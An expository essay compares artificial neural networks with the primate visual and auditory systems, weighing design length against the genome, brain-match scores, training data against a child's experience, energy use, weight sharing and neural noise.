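The standard vision transformer, ViT-B, has 12 blocks with the same structure but different weights. Its designers chose the size of the image squares (16 pixels), the number of blocks (12), the length of the lists that pass between them (768 numbers), the number of comparisons each block makes in parallel (12) and the width of each block's inner network (3,072 units). Nearly everything else follows from how one block works. These five choices give about 7 million parameters per block and 86 million in total.

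The training instructions can be short too. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) explains in one paragraph how most of its convolutional networks were trained. Each network goes through the images 100 times in batches of 512, while the program randomly crops and flips the images. The corrections to the weights get larger over the first five passes and then gradually smaller. The instructions for training transformers are usually somewhat longer.

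A plain version of the network and its training program might take 300 lines of code. At 40 characters per line and eight bits per character, that is about 1e5 bits, or 12 kilobytes. At 16 bits each, ViT-B's trained weights take up 1.4e9 bits, over ten thousand times as much.

This rough estimate leaves out most of what makes the program work. The 300 lines rely on software libraries with millions of lines, chips that took decades to develop, and curated data. Picking one of 1,000 categories takes about 10 bits, so the labels on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images hold up to 1.3e7 bits, a hundred times as much as the program. A genome also depends on things it does not describe, since it needs a living cell to read it and surroundings for the animal to learn from. Neither the program nor the genome includes the search that found its design, in which engineers or natural selection discarded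 the failures.

### Cell types, areas and feedback

The visual system has many more kinds of parts than the transformer. The retina has 20 to 40 types of ganglion cell alone. In 2020 Yan and colleagues used gene activity to distinguish 63 types of amacrine cell in mice, which helped bring the count for the whole mouse retina to around 130 types of neuron. Nern and colleagues' catalogue of the fruit fly's visual system lists more than 700 types. For the entire human brain, Siletti and colleagues sorted over three million cell nuclei into 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters in 2023.

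The cortex also has a complicated layout. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) analysed 19 visual areas in people. A 1991 survey of macaques by Felleman and Van Essen listed 32 areas and 305 connections between them. According to *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* (Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino, 2025), every forward connection on the route from V1 to the inferior temporal cortex has at least one backward or sideways counterpart.

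These counts may make the design look more complicated than it is. The number of cell types depends on how finely researchers divide them, and two types can differ in their genes but do the same job. Siletti and colleagues also found that cell types were especially diverse outside the cortex, in the midbrain and hindbrain. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) notes that the visual and auditory cortex have very similar wiring, and that neuroscientists have long suspected that the cortex consists of many copies of one basic circuit. If they are right, the cortex has something in common with the transformer, whose standard block also works for both pictures and speech.

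### What a genome can hold

Zador calculated how far the genome falls short of a complete wiring diagram. Naming one target among 1e11 neurons takes about 37 bits, so listing the targets of 1e14 synapses takes:

37 bits × 1e14 synapses = 3.7e15 bits

The human genome has about 3e9 letters of two bits each, or 6e9 bits in all, which makes it about 600,000 times too small. Moravec's earlier figure of 10,000 was lower mainly because he allowed only one bit per synapse.

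The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table showing which of them connect would take less than 1e5 bits, a tiny part of its genome. The human genome is too small to list every connection in the brain, a limit Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. It has to contain rules for wiring instead. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size.

| What is described | Approximate bits |
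|---|---|
| Fly motion circuit, 3,693 numbers at ten bits each | 4e4 |
| Vision transformer and its training program | 1e5 |
| ImageNet's training labels | 1.3e7 |
| Trained weights of ViT-B | 1.4e9 |
| Entire human genome | 6e9 |
| List of all connections in a human brain | 3.7e15 |

The genome sets an upper limit on the length of the brain's inherited design, but the design could be far shorter. The same DNA also produces a liver and a skeleton, and much of it has no known function. If a thousandth of the genome dealt with vision, the visual system's design would take 6e6 bits, 60 times as many as the transformer's. Nobody knows the right fraction. Some biological designs are short, since the model of the fly's motion circuit takes fewer bits than the transformer's code.

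Comparing the genome with the code also favours the machine in one respect, because the code describes a network that cannot recognise anything until it is trained. Animals can do some things without learning them. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and mice defend themselves against looming shapes they have not learned to fear. Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate, and that training an artificial network does the work of both evolution and learning. A fairer test would measure how short a description can be and still produce a network that works without training.

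### Compressing a network through the bottleneck

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, ran such a test. They used a small "genomic" network to generate the weights of a larger one:

1. They trained the large network on its task for several steps.
2. They gave each of its units a label made of ones and zeros, and trained the small network to take the labels of any two units and output the strength of the connection between them.
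3. They replaced the large network's weights with the small network's outputs.
4. They repeated the process many times, then tested the large network without any further training.

| Task | Weights in large network | Compression | Accuracy without further training | Fully trained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 6e5 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 6e5 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
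| Small colour photographs | 1.4e6 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Small colour photographs | 1.4e6 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

When the team shuffled the generated weights for the digit task, accuracy fell to 10 percent, the score expected from guessing on either task, so the small network had stored a specific pattern of connections and not just a good range of values. A network that played a video game performed nearly as well after 492-fold compression.

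A network with 600,000 weights can be described by about 2,000 numbers and still work quite well. By the same reasoning, we can infer little about the complexity of the brain's design from its enormous number of synapses.

The experiment does not show that a whole cortex could fit through the bottleneck. That would require compression by a factor of 100,000 to a million, and the photograph network lost a good deal of accuracy at 92-fold compression. Larger networks may compress better, because the smallest possible genomic network grows only with the logarithm of the number of units. The team kept the large network's layout fixed, so the genomic network did not have to describe it. They also adjusted the genomic network to match weights that the large one had learned, whereas animals cannot write what they learn into their DNA.

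Real genomes don't produce identical brains either. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* presents a 2024 model in which the genome sets only the probabilities of different connection strengths between cell types, so one genome can produce many wiring diagrams.

### Whether the brain needs its feedback

A recurrent circuit sends signals back to cells that have already responded, so the same cells can process a picture several times. Most image classifiers have no such loops. In *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical*, Kar and colleagues (2019) investigated whether primates need these loops to recognise objects. They tested people, monkeys and the early network AlexNet on 1,320 pictures, and picked out 266 that the primates recognised much better than AlexNet and 149 that the primates and AlexNet recognised about equally well.

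The team then recorded from 424 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of two monkeys. They measured how long it took before each object could be identified from the activity there as accurately as the monkeys identified it. The median was 115 milliseconds for the pictures AlexNet could handle and 145 for those it could not. The cells began responding to both sets at the same time, so the delay came from further processing. AlexNet's features predicted 44 percent of the explainable variation in the cells' early activity, but less than 20 percent later on, when the objects in many of the hard pictures became identifiable.

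Kar and DiCarlo later silenced part of the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, which exchanges signals with the visual areas. As *Towards a more general understanding of the algorithmic utility of recurrent connections* describes, the monkeys got much worse at recognising the pictures that take longer, but hardly any worse at the others. This is stronger evidence than timing alone that the brain needs the feedback.

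A machine can apparently do much of that work without feedback. In the 2019 experiment, networks with more than 20 layers and no loops predicted the late activity better than AlexNet did, and so did a four-layer network with loops. More layers may substitute for more passes through the same layer. A loop saves tissue but takes time, while extra layers need more parameters. Neither makes the description much longer, since an instruction to run a layer again is about as short as one to add another layer.

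Maniquet and colleagues compared 218 people with 15 networks on pictures that were cluttered, scrambled or partly hidden. Larger networks did better whether or not they had loops. Among networks with loops, but not those without, the larger ones also matched people's particular confusions less closely. The loops in these networks may be poor copies of the brain's, but the results give engineers little reason to add loops to networks that recognise still pictures.

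### Better behaviour without a better neural match

If the cortex's structure matters, networks that match its performance might still differ from it internally. Brain-Score, a set of tests for comparing networks with primates, measures both behavioural and internal similarity. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) lists Brain-Score's main parts as object recognition behaviour and the responses of neurons in V1, V2, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex.

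The neural test predicts each neuron's response to a picture from a weighted sum of a network's internal units. Gokce and Schrimpf used a version that fits the weights on 90 percent of the pictures and checks the predictions on the rest. The behavioural test measures whether the network confuses the same objects as primates do. Both scores are adjusted for the highest score possible, so a perfect match is 1.

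Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks of different designs and sizes, and fitted curves to their scores:

behavioural match = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

neural match = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

C is the training compute in units of 1e13 FLOP. When training compute rises from 1e17 to 1e20 FLOP, the behavioural curve rises from 0.19 to 0.47 and the neural curve from 0.35 to 0.44. The behavioural curve can keep rising towards 1, while the neural curve cannot exceed 0.48, but halving the behavioural curve's remaining distance from 1 takes about 100,000 times as much compute.

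Design mattered most before the networks had learned much. Some convolutional networks matched neurons fairly well even with random weights, and a recurrent network called CORnet-S matched them well after little training. Transformers started with lower scores. With enough training data, all the designs reached similar scores, so none had captured something that the others missed.

*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) found the same levelling off in eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. But training networks on brain recordings as well as photographs improved the match in most cases, and it kept improving with more recordings. Part of the limit therefore comes from training networks only to label pictures, and they may not need a more complicated design to get past it.

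### Small models of single neurons

The networks in these comparisons have millions of parameters, which makes it hard to tell how complicated the neurons' own behaviour is. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) tried to find the smallest models that could predict the responses of neurons in macaque area V4. They began with a model of 60 million parameters and produced models 5,000 times smaller, with about 12,000 parameters each and comparable accuracy. They also greatly compressed models of V1 and the inferior temporal cortex.

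An earlier preprint, *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex* (Cowley, Stan and colleagues, 2023), describes the method. The team trained the large model on the responses of V4 neurons to about 78,000 pictures, then used it to predict responses to 12 million more. For each neuron, they trained a separate small network on those predictions and removed filters that contributed little.

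| Model in the 2023 preprint | Median share of explainable variation predicted |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained to label photographs | 45% |
| Large model trained on V4 recordings | 60% |
| Compact models | 55% |
| Small network trained directly on the recordings | 11% |

As the last result shows, the large model was still useful because a small network could represent what a neuron does but could not learn this from the available recordings alone.

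The compact models were small enough to analyze filter by filter. One that responded to small dots combined four filters that detected a dot's corners with two that suppressed the model's response to large edges. The corner signals overlapped and added up for a small dot but not for a large one, where the edge filters reduced the total. The models also predicted new results. When the team generated pictures to excite particular model neurons, the real neurons responded about 2.5 times as strongly as they did to ordinary pictures.

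### A simple cortex or a narrow test

These results could mean that the cortex is simpler than it looks. Compact models of different V4 neurons had similar early filters and differed mainly in how they combined them, which suggests that the neurons reuse a common set of parts. In *Compression-enabled interpretability of voxelwise encoding models*, compressed networks also predicted human brain scans better than the original network in parts of several visual areas.

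Even if a small model can describe one neuron, a model of all of V4 could still be large. Macaque V4 has about 68 million neurons, so modeling each one separately with 12,000 parameters would take about 8e11 parameters. That is more than twice the number of synapses in V4, which is 3.4e11 using Bostrom's figure of 5,000 per neuron, although each model also reproduces the processing done by the areas before V4. Sharing filters between the models would greatly reduce the total, but nobody has measured by how much for a complete area.

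Alternatively, the tests may miss most of what the cortex does. Cowley and colleagues showed each still picture for a tenth of a second and counted the spikes in a single window of the same length. By their own account, their models leave out several functions of V4, including attention, adaptation, learning and the planning of eye movements. Feedback probably matters more for several of these than for a first look at a picture. Even within the test, the compact models failed to predict 45 percent of the explainable variation.

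High scores on such tests can also hide large differences. Höfling and colleagues compared 47 networks with brain scans of ten people watching short videos. On one common measure, the best networks, despite their very different designs, predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as other people's brain activity did. The team then checked whether each network also reproduced how activity in one visual area relates to activity in the others. This pattern was very similar from person to person, but even top-ranked networks often failed to reproduce it.

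The scores may be too high. Researchers usually divide a network's score by the noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score that noisy recordings allow. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, found that existing methods underestimate this ceiling in various settings, which would make networks look closer to the brain than they are.

The evidence that the cortex is simple is fairly good for how single neurons respond to still pictures, and weak for everything else. The early forecasters' third claim holds up well for labelling photographs, because a few hundred lines of code and a large set of labelled pictures are enough to build a system about as accurate as people. But labelling photographs is only one of the visual cortex's jobs, and the length of a design for all of them is unknown because nobody has built a machine that does them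 all.

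## The cost of learning and of energy

Whisper large seems to need less computation to transcribe speech than the human speech areas do, but that count leaves out its training. OpenAI ran the network through 680,000 hours of audio two to three times. Training takes about three times as much computation as ordinary running, because the program also has to work out how to correct each weight. Three passes come to:

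680,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9e10 FLOP × 3 × 3 passes ≈ 2e21 FLOP

The same amount of computation would be enough to transcribe speech non-stop for 700 years. In a child, the same tissue hears speech and learns from it, so learning takes a few years of that tissue's normal activity.

### What a child sees and hears

A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has had about 22,000 waking hours by the age of five. Eyes jump to a new target about three times a second, which makes about 240 million glances in that time. Speech is harder to estimate. A fairly talkative home would provide about three hours a day, or 10 million words a year, which adds up to 5,500 hours over five years.

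| | Child by age five | Model | Model's share relative to the child's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 22,000 hours | V-JEPA 2: over 1 million hours | 45 times |
| Images | 2.4e8 glances | DINOv3: 1.7e9 images | 7 times |
| Images | 2.4e8 glances | PEcore: 8.6e10 captioned images, with repeats | 360 times |
| Speech | 5,500 hours | Whisper: 680,000 hours | 120 times |

Older systems needed less training data. ImageNet's training set has 1.28 million photographs, only as many as the glances a child makes in ten days, and Deep Speech 2 learned from about twice as much speech as a five-year-old has heard. But each ImageNet photograph shows something new and comes with a label, while a child sees the same kitchen thousands of times and only occasionally hears the name of something in it. Deep Speech 2 also learned from transcripts, which children don't get.

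The material a child learns from is also of poor quality by engineering standards. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) used a compressed version of Whisper to transcribe recordings from cameras that young children wore at home. The model got 35 percent of the words wrong.

### Networks that learn from a child's recordings

Head cameras let researchers test how much of the gap comes from the learner and how much from the material it learns from. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from one child's head camera, matching frames with the words people were saying at the time. Given a word and four frames from the same child's recordings, the network picked the right frame 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captioned images, scored 67 percent.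 On pictures of single objects against a white background, the child-trained network scored 35 percent. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) notes that researchers still question how robust and general this kind of learning is.

In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) trained ordinary vision transformers, without language or labels, on 472 hours of video from three children, about 40 days of waking life. They then froze the networks and tested the learned features on nine tasks, such as recognising objects and places, adding at most one trained layer.

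| Training material | Average score, relative to a network trained on all of ImageNet |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 19% |
| One child, 137 to 194 hours | 65–70% |
| All three children, 472 hours | 70% |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 70% |
| 200 hours of varied YouTube clips | 75% |

The networks grouped dogs with dogs and vehicles with vehicles without being given these categories. They also relied more on backgrounds than the ImageNet network did. A related model that filled in the missing half of a picture usually got an object's colour and rough outline right but did poorly on details such as a dog's legs.

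Movement, which still frames discard, seems to help models learn about objects. *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective* (2024) reports that models trained on video from one child learned more accurate and robust representations of objects than models trained on still frames from the same video.

The best results so far come from a network designed around movement. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained it on 868 hours of video from 34 children, about three months of waking experience. It works like this:

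1. The network receives one complete frame and a tenth of the patches from a second frame, taken 150 to 450 milliseconds later. It learns to predict the rest of the second frame.
2. To find an object after training, a short program pretends that one patch of it has moved.
3. The program checks which other patches the network now expects to move too. Those patches belong to the same object.

Similar programs extract motion, depth and simple physical effects, such as what happens to a cup when a hand pulls away the object beneath it. On motion, the network performed nearly as well as specialised systems trained on labelled examples, and it correctly identified the farther of two points more than 90 percent of the time. It was nearly perfect on most of the physical tests, while V-JEPA 2 trained on the same recordings was not. A version trained on 132 hours of recordings from one child did about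 as well on most tasks, even when it went through the clips only once, in roughly the order the child had experienced them.

Aw and colleagues compared the network mostly with other machines, so they can't say how it ranks against a real infant. The network does not learn the names of things, and it uses only two frames, so it could not keep track of a hidden toy.

### How much has to be built in

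Psychologists have long argued about whether infants are born with concepts such as "object" or learn them. Orhan and Lake think their results make strong innate assumptions look less necessary, because a general-purpose network learned to pick out many objects from a few weeks of video. They leave open whether more video would close the remaining gap. Matching a realistic childhood would require 50 to 100 times as much video as they had.

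The networks in these experiments learned by a method that brains probably cannot use, which may make learning look easier than it is for a child. But they were also at a disadvantage, because they could only watch, while children choose what to pick up and look at. They still benefited from the child's choices, because a child who already had some idea of where to look was aiming the camera.

Aw and colleagues' design suggests that a little built-in structure can replace a lot of data. Their network was shown all of one frame and little of the other, and performance fell substantially when they hid equal parts of both instead. They also wrote the short programs that extract objects and depth, so the network did not have to learn them. They compare these programs to neural circuits that evolution might specify, and point out that the programs are compact enough to fit in a genome. On this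 view, a newborn inherits ways of learning about objects and using what it learns, but little or no knowledge of particular objects.

### Five years of brain activity

The earlier estimates of synaptic events per second make it possible to compare training with a childhood. Five years last 1.6e8 seconds, including sleep.

| Task | Synaptic events in five years | Training compute of a leading model |
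|---|---|---|
| Speech | 4e19 to 1.3e21 | Whisper large: 2e21 FLOP |
| Recognising objects | 6e19 to 6e20 | Smaller SigLIP 2: at least 3e22 FLOP |

At one FLOP per event, Whisper's training took between 1.5 and 50 times as much computation as the child's speech areas, although Whisper also learned many languages. For object recognition, SigLIP 2's training took 50 to 500 times as much as the child's learning. At 100 FLOP per event, Whisper would have used less computation than the child, and SigLIP 2 about the same amount. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, which makes the higher values of FLOP per event more plausible here than for running a finished system.

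ResNet-152 took only 1e19 FLOP to train, less than any of these estimates, but it does not recognise objects as well as people do. Small networks can also take more compute to train than they appear to. A full count for EUPE-ViT-B, for example, would include training all the larger networks that its own training depended on.

### Whether evolution belongs on the bill

One objection to comparing a network with a five-year-old is that the network starts from random weights, while the child starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of natural selection. Zador's view that training takes the place of both evolution and learning implies that the comparison should count evolution as well as the child's own learning.

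Counting all the computation in our evolutionary history toward human learning makes any machine's computation look small. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated that all the nervous systems in that history performed around 1e41 FLOP. Dividing that among the 100 billion or so people who have ever lived gives 1e30 FLOP each, over ten million times what SigLIP 2 needed.

But most of that computation went into keeping animals alive, and the genome can pass on at most 6e9 bits of the result. Machines also benefit from evolution, though its computation isn't counted as part of their training. People with evolved eyes took the photographs, centered their subjects and wrote the captions, and people with evolved ears typed the transcripts used to train Whisper. Engineers also discarded many designs and training runs before arriving at the published ones.

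Whether to count the search that produced each system depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone who wants to know how hard it is to discover a working perception system should count the search on both sides, however roughly, but someone who wants another copy should count neither because both searches are already complete. Moravec and Bostrom were mostly asking how much computation a finished system would use, which doesn't depend on how much evolution needed to produce one.

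Copying, which Moravec had counted among the robot's advantages, favours the machine much more clearly. Training Whisper took as much computation as transcribing about 6 million hours of speech. If a million people each use it to transcribe six hours, training accounts for half of the total computation, and its share falls with further use. Every child has to go through the five years again. In practice, companies keep training new models, so training continues to use energy. *Small is Sufficient* (da Silva Barros, Giroire and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that running models accounts for about 60 percent of machine learning's energy use.

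### Joules per picture and per minute

The human brain uses about 20 watts. If the cortex uses half of that, the visual areas, which make up a quarter of the cortex, use 2.5 watts. *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems* gives 20 watts for the cortex alone, which would double the figure for the visual areas to 5 watts. The route from V1 to the inferior temporal cortex has about 4 percent of the cortex's neurons, so it would use 0.4 to 0.9 watts. The speech areas would use 0.3 to 2 watts.

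AI Energy Score, a public leaderboard, lists the energy that models in data centres use per thousand queries. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* explains that the tests run on Nvidia's H100 chip and count only the chip's energy. Such chips account for 50 to 70 percent of a data centre's power, according to *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), so the total energy use is 1.4 to 2 times the listed figure.

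In *NPUsper*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) reduced the power needed for live transcription with Whisper base on a Samsung Galaxy S25 phone to 0.46 watts above idle. The smallest figure comes from *Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers* (Fanariotis, Orphanoudakis and Fotopoulos, 2025), which tested a reduced version of MobileNetV2 on a chip for sensors and wearables.

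| Task | System | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Label one picture | Brain, V1 to inferior temporal cortex, 0.1 seconds | 0.04–0.09 J |
| | Reduced MobileNetV2, microcontroller | 0.0004 J |
| | EUPE-ViT-B, phone, if it draws 2 to 10 watts | 0.1–0.55 J |
| | ViT-B, H100 chip | 2.1 J |
| Transcribe one minute | Brain, auditory and speech areas | 18–120 J |
| | Whisper base, phone | 28 J |
| | Whisper large v3, H100 chip, if clips last 30 seconds | 620 J |

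The microcontroller uses at most a hundredth of the brain's energy, but its network has roughly a fifth of the parameters of the full MobileNetV2, which was already much less accurate than people. EUPE-ViT-B is a fairer comparison, and the brain probably uses somewhat less energy than the phone does to run it. For speech, the phone's energy use is within the brain's range, but Whisper base makes more mistakes than people do, and Whisper large did not fit in the phone's memory.

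The H100 figures are high partly because the chip was handling little work at a time. If it ran at 40 percent of its rated speed, as chips do in well-tuned training runs, labelling a picture with EUPE-ViT-B would take about 0.06 joules, the same as the brain uses. Reaching that speed requires processing many pictures together. A company with millions of users can do this, but an animal has to process what it sees right away.

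Live speech recognition has a similar problem. Whisper's encoder takes 30 seconds of audio at a time, so a simple live version fills the rest of the window with silence and reruns the encoder every second. Durmus, Okan and colleagues (2025) calculate in *WhisperKit* that one minute of speech then requires 60 encoder runs, enough to process 30 minutes of recorded audio. At 2.27e12 FLOP per run, that is 2.3e12 FLOP/s, so Whisper large no longer uses clearly less computation than the brain's speech areas. Better software recovers much of the loss. Lee and colleagues cut power by a factor of six to nine compared with earlier live systems, mainly by processing only new audio and a little of the preceding audio.

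### Moving data costs more than arithmetic

If energy simply followed the number of operations, MobileNetV2 would use about a thirteenth as much as ResNet-50. On AI Energy Score's H100, it uses slightly more: 1.5 joules per picture compared with 1.4. Speech recognisers are further out of order:

| Recogniser | Parameters | Energy per clip |
|---|---|---|
| MMS, from Meta | 1 billion | 15 J |
| Whisper tiny | 39 million | 48 J |
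| Whisper large v3 | 1.55 billion | 312 J |

MMS has 25 times as many parameters as Whisper tiny but uses a third of the energy. It labels all the time steps of a clip in one pass, so the chip can load each weight once and use it many times. Whisper writes one token at a time, and the chip has to reload the decoder's weights for each token.

Loading a model's parameters from memory takes far more energy than computing with them. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* reports that adding two 32-bit numbers may take 20 femtojoules (2e-14 joules), while fetching them from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, about 64,000 times as much. *Neuromorphic engineering* gives a smaller ratio, a thousand to one, for fetching a single byte from outside the chip. Whisper large's decoder has about 9e8 parameters of two bytes each. At 1.3 nanojoules for eight bytes, reading them all takes 0.3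 joules per token. The arithmetic would take about 4e-5 joules if every operation used as much energy as an addition. Multiplications use more, but not nearly enough to make up the difference.

Measurements on small devices fit this account. Durmus and colleagues changed how Whisper's decoder stores its record of earlier tokens, so that the chip updates it in place rather than passing it in and out at every step. This cut power from 1.5 to 0.3 watts without changing the network or its task. *Seeing at the Edge* (2026) found that vision-language models on small accelerators use 5 to 6 millijoules to process each image token, while one of the models tested used 676 to generate each token. The absolute values are uncalibrated, but a hundredfold difference is hard to explain by arithmetic, since processing a token and generating one take similar numbers of operations.

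A synapse stores its strength where it uses it, so the brain needs no energy to move that strength from elsewhere. Sending spikes still takes energy. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* cites a finding that communication takes 35 times as much energy as computation in the human cortex. But one spike travels along a branching fibre to thousands of synapses. A conventional chip saves energy by reusing each weight it loads, so weight sharing reduces energy use as well as the number of parameters. Reuse helps least when a very large network has to process one input at a time.

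### Event cameras and neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate the nervous system's layout, usually by placing memory beside the circuits that do the arithmetic, and sometimes by computing only when a spike arrives. In 2023 IBM reported that its NorthPole chip used about a twenty-fifth as much energy per image to run ResNet-50 as a graphics processor made with similar manufacturing technology. NorthPole does not use spikes. Most of its advantage comes from keeping all the network's weights on the chip, which limits the network's size. Its 224 megabytes of memory can easily hold a photograph classifier but not Whisper large, even at four bits per parameter.

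Event cameras also save energy by giving the chip behind them less to process. Speck, a chip described in 2024, combines an event camera with a network of spiking units. It uses 0.42 milliwatts when nothing moves and as little as 0.7 milliwatts while recognising simple things such as hand gestures. The human visual cortex uses thousands of times more power, but it also does a far larger job. The saving shrinks when the camera itself moves, because then nearly every pixel changes.

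### Where biology still leads

Engineered systems can match the brain's energy use on narrow tasks, but they use far more energy on open-ended questions. *From Single-Shot QA to Continuous Perception* (2026) measured 943 joules for one 256-token answer from Gemma 3, an open vision-language model with 12 billion parameters, on a small Nvidia computer of the kind used in robots. That much energy could run a whole human brain for 47 seconds. Most people can count the blocks in a picture in a few seconds, and they are more likely than the model to be right.

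The energy gap is wider for learning. An H100 running at 40 percent of its rated speed would need about 15,000 kilowatt-hours for SigLIP 2's training compute, while the route from V1 to the inferior temporal cortex uses 20 to 40 over five years. Whisper's training would need about 1,000 kilowatt-hours, compared with 13 to 90 for its biological counterpart. Biological systems also still learn from much less material, at least for names and categories. Aw and colleagues' network suggests that this lead may already be small for motion and depth.

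## Why some replacements were cheap and others were not

Some machines do the work of nervous tissue with far fewer parameters or operations, but others need at least as many. In the table, a ratio above 1 means that the tissue has more connections, or does more computation, than the machine. For the cochlea and the three human tasks at the bottom, each spike at a synapse counts as one FLOP.

| Job | Match with the animal | Synapses per parameter | Tissue's computation relative to machine's | Machine's design |
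|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | Partial: edges and motion, or firing in limited tests | about 4,500 | 10 for Moravec's program, 0.0001–0.001 for deep networks | Simpler |
| Cochlea (spectrogram) | Good for words, poor for locating sounds | no trained parameters | 0.5 in silence | Much simpler |
| Fly motion detection | Finer than the fly's, but for motion only | 1–9 | 0.01–0.05 | No simpler |
| Labelling photographs | Roughly human on ordinary pictures | 40,000 | 1–10 | Probably simpler |
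| General visual understanding | Well below human for the open models counted here | 20–85 | 0.005–0.05 | Unknown |
| Speech recognition | Human for one clear speaker | 1,500–5,000 | 3–90 | Probably simpler |

The computation ratios in the last three rows would be a hundred times higher at 100 FLOP per spike, the top of Carlsmith's range. The fly's ratio doesn't depend on the assumed FLOP per spike, because researchers can run its circuit as a program and count the operations.

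Machines nearly always need fewer parameters than their biological counterparts, but speech on fairly easy recordings is the only case where they clearly need less computation. The two reductions have different causes.

### One set of weights for the whole image

A layer near the start of ResNet-50 applies 64 filters at every point of a 56 × 56 grid. Each filter covers 3 × 3 points and reads 64 numbers at each of them, so the layer has:

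3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights

If every point needed its own copy of the filters, the layer would have:

36,864 × 56 × 56 ≈ 116 million weights

Both versions perform about 116 million multiplications per image. Sharing reduces the memory by a factor of 3,136 and leaves the computation unchanged.

Nervous tissue has to build the larger version, without shared weights. Sharing weights would require distant synapses to keep identical strengths, and *Score Broadcast and Decorrelation* (2026) notes that no known mechanism carries the values between them.

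Separate copies also make learning harder, because each one learns only from its own part of the picture. *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018) reports that networks without sharing did considerably worse than convolutional networks and took far longer to train. But in *Learning in the Machine* (2019), Ott, Linstead and colleagues trained networks without sharing on pictures shifted to many positions, much as objects shift in a video. These networks matched standard ones, and their separate copies learned roughly similar weights. *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks* (2021) proposes that a sleep-like phase, in which sideways connections coordinate groups of neurons, could have a similar effect. A brain may therefore see as well as a network that shares weights, but it still needs separate synapses for each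 copy.

Weight sharing explains only part of the 40,000-to-1 ratio for photographs. EUPE-ViT-B applies the same weights to each of the 196 squares in a 224 × 224 image. Giving every square its own weights would increase the network from 86 million parameters to 17 billion, which would still leave about 200 synapses per parameter. At ten images per second, the network would use each weight ten times a second, while the average cortical synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which accounts for another factor of 10 to 100. The remaining factor of 2 to 20 is the actual reduction in computation. It falls to the table's 1 to 10 when a multiplication and an addition count as two operations.

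Sharing parameters helps the machine less in speech, because sound arrives over time, so the brain can also reuse its synapses from one moment to the next. But Whisper large uses its average parameter about 30 times per second, which is 30 to 300 times as often as a cortical synapse receives a spike. This more frequent use explains a large part of Whisper's advantage in parameter count.

Sharing works best when the same operation is useful everywhere, as edge detection is. It does little to compress a large store of separate facts, such as what a flag looks like in the wind or how books fit on a shelf. This is probably one reason the ratio falls so far for general visual understanding. Sharing could have saved a lot in the fly's case, since one number is enough to describe every 400 connections in its motion circuit, but engineers mostly used larger networks, partly to get finer results.

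### Fast parts used again and again

A single circuit that performs a billion multiplications per second could run the ResNet-50 layer above on nearly nine images per second. Biological tissue would need 116 million synapses working in parallel to run the same layer, so the chip uses far fewer parts to do the same number of multiplications.

In these six cases, fast parts have greatly reduced the amount of hardware but have done little to reduce the computation. The fast Fourier transform in a speech recogniser's front end takes about 23,000 operations for 512 samples, whereas calculating each frequency separately would take about 2 million. That saving doesn't depend on fast parts, because the transform needs only nine stages in a row and slow parts could carry them out if they were accurate enough. The ear also separates frequencies mechanically, so the transform saves nothing compared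 with the ear's nerve cells. Image classifiers don't rely on long chains of steps either. EUPE-ViT-B has 12 blocks in sequence, and most of the work within each block could happen at once.

### Noise and redundancy

Reliable parts are more likely to have reduced the computation needed, because digital circuits don't have to average out the noise of unreliable synapses. In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) simulated a circuit of 31,346 rat neurons and restarted it twice from the same state, with different random noise. Within 20 milliseconds, the cells' voltages differed by more than half as much as they would in unrelated runs. When the team switched the noise off, a single extra spike still made the circuit's activity diverge. But when the circuit received signals from the thalamus, it responded reliably, with spikes repeating to within milliseconds,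 so sensory signals may need less averaging than the behaviour of a single synapse suggests.

According to *Variability of Neuronal Responses*, one widely held view is that the brain reduces noise by pooling about 100 neurons with similar responses. Replacing such a pool with one precise number could save a factor of 100. However, nearby neurons share some of their noise, and averaging cannot remove the shared part. If r is the correlation between the noise in any two cells, n cells are worth only this many independent ones:

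n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

When the noise in different cells has a correlation of 0.1, averaging 100 cells reduces it about as much as averaging nine independent cells, and no number of cells reduces it more than ten independent cells would. So if reducing noise were the only benefit, natural selection would only weakly favor very large pools.

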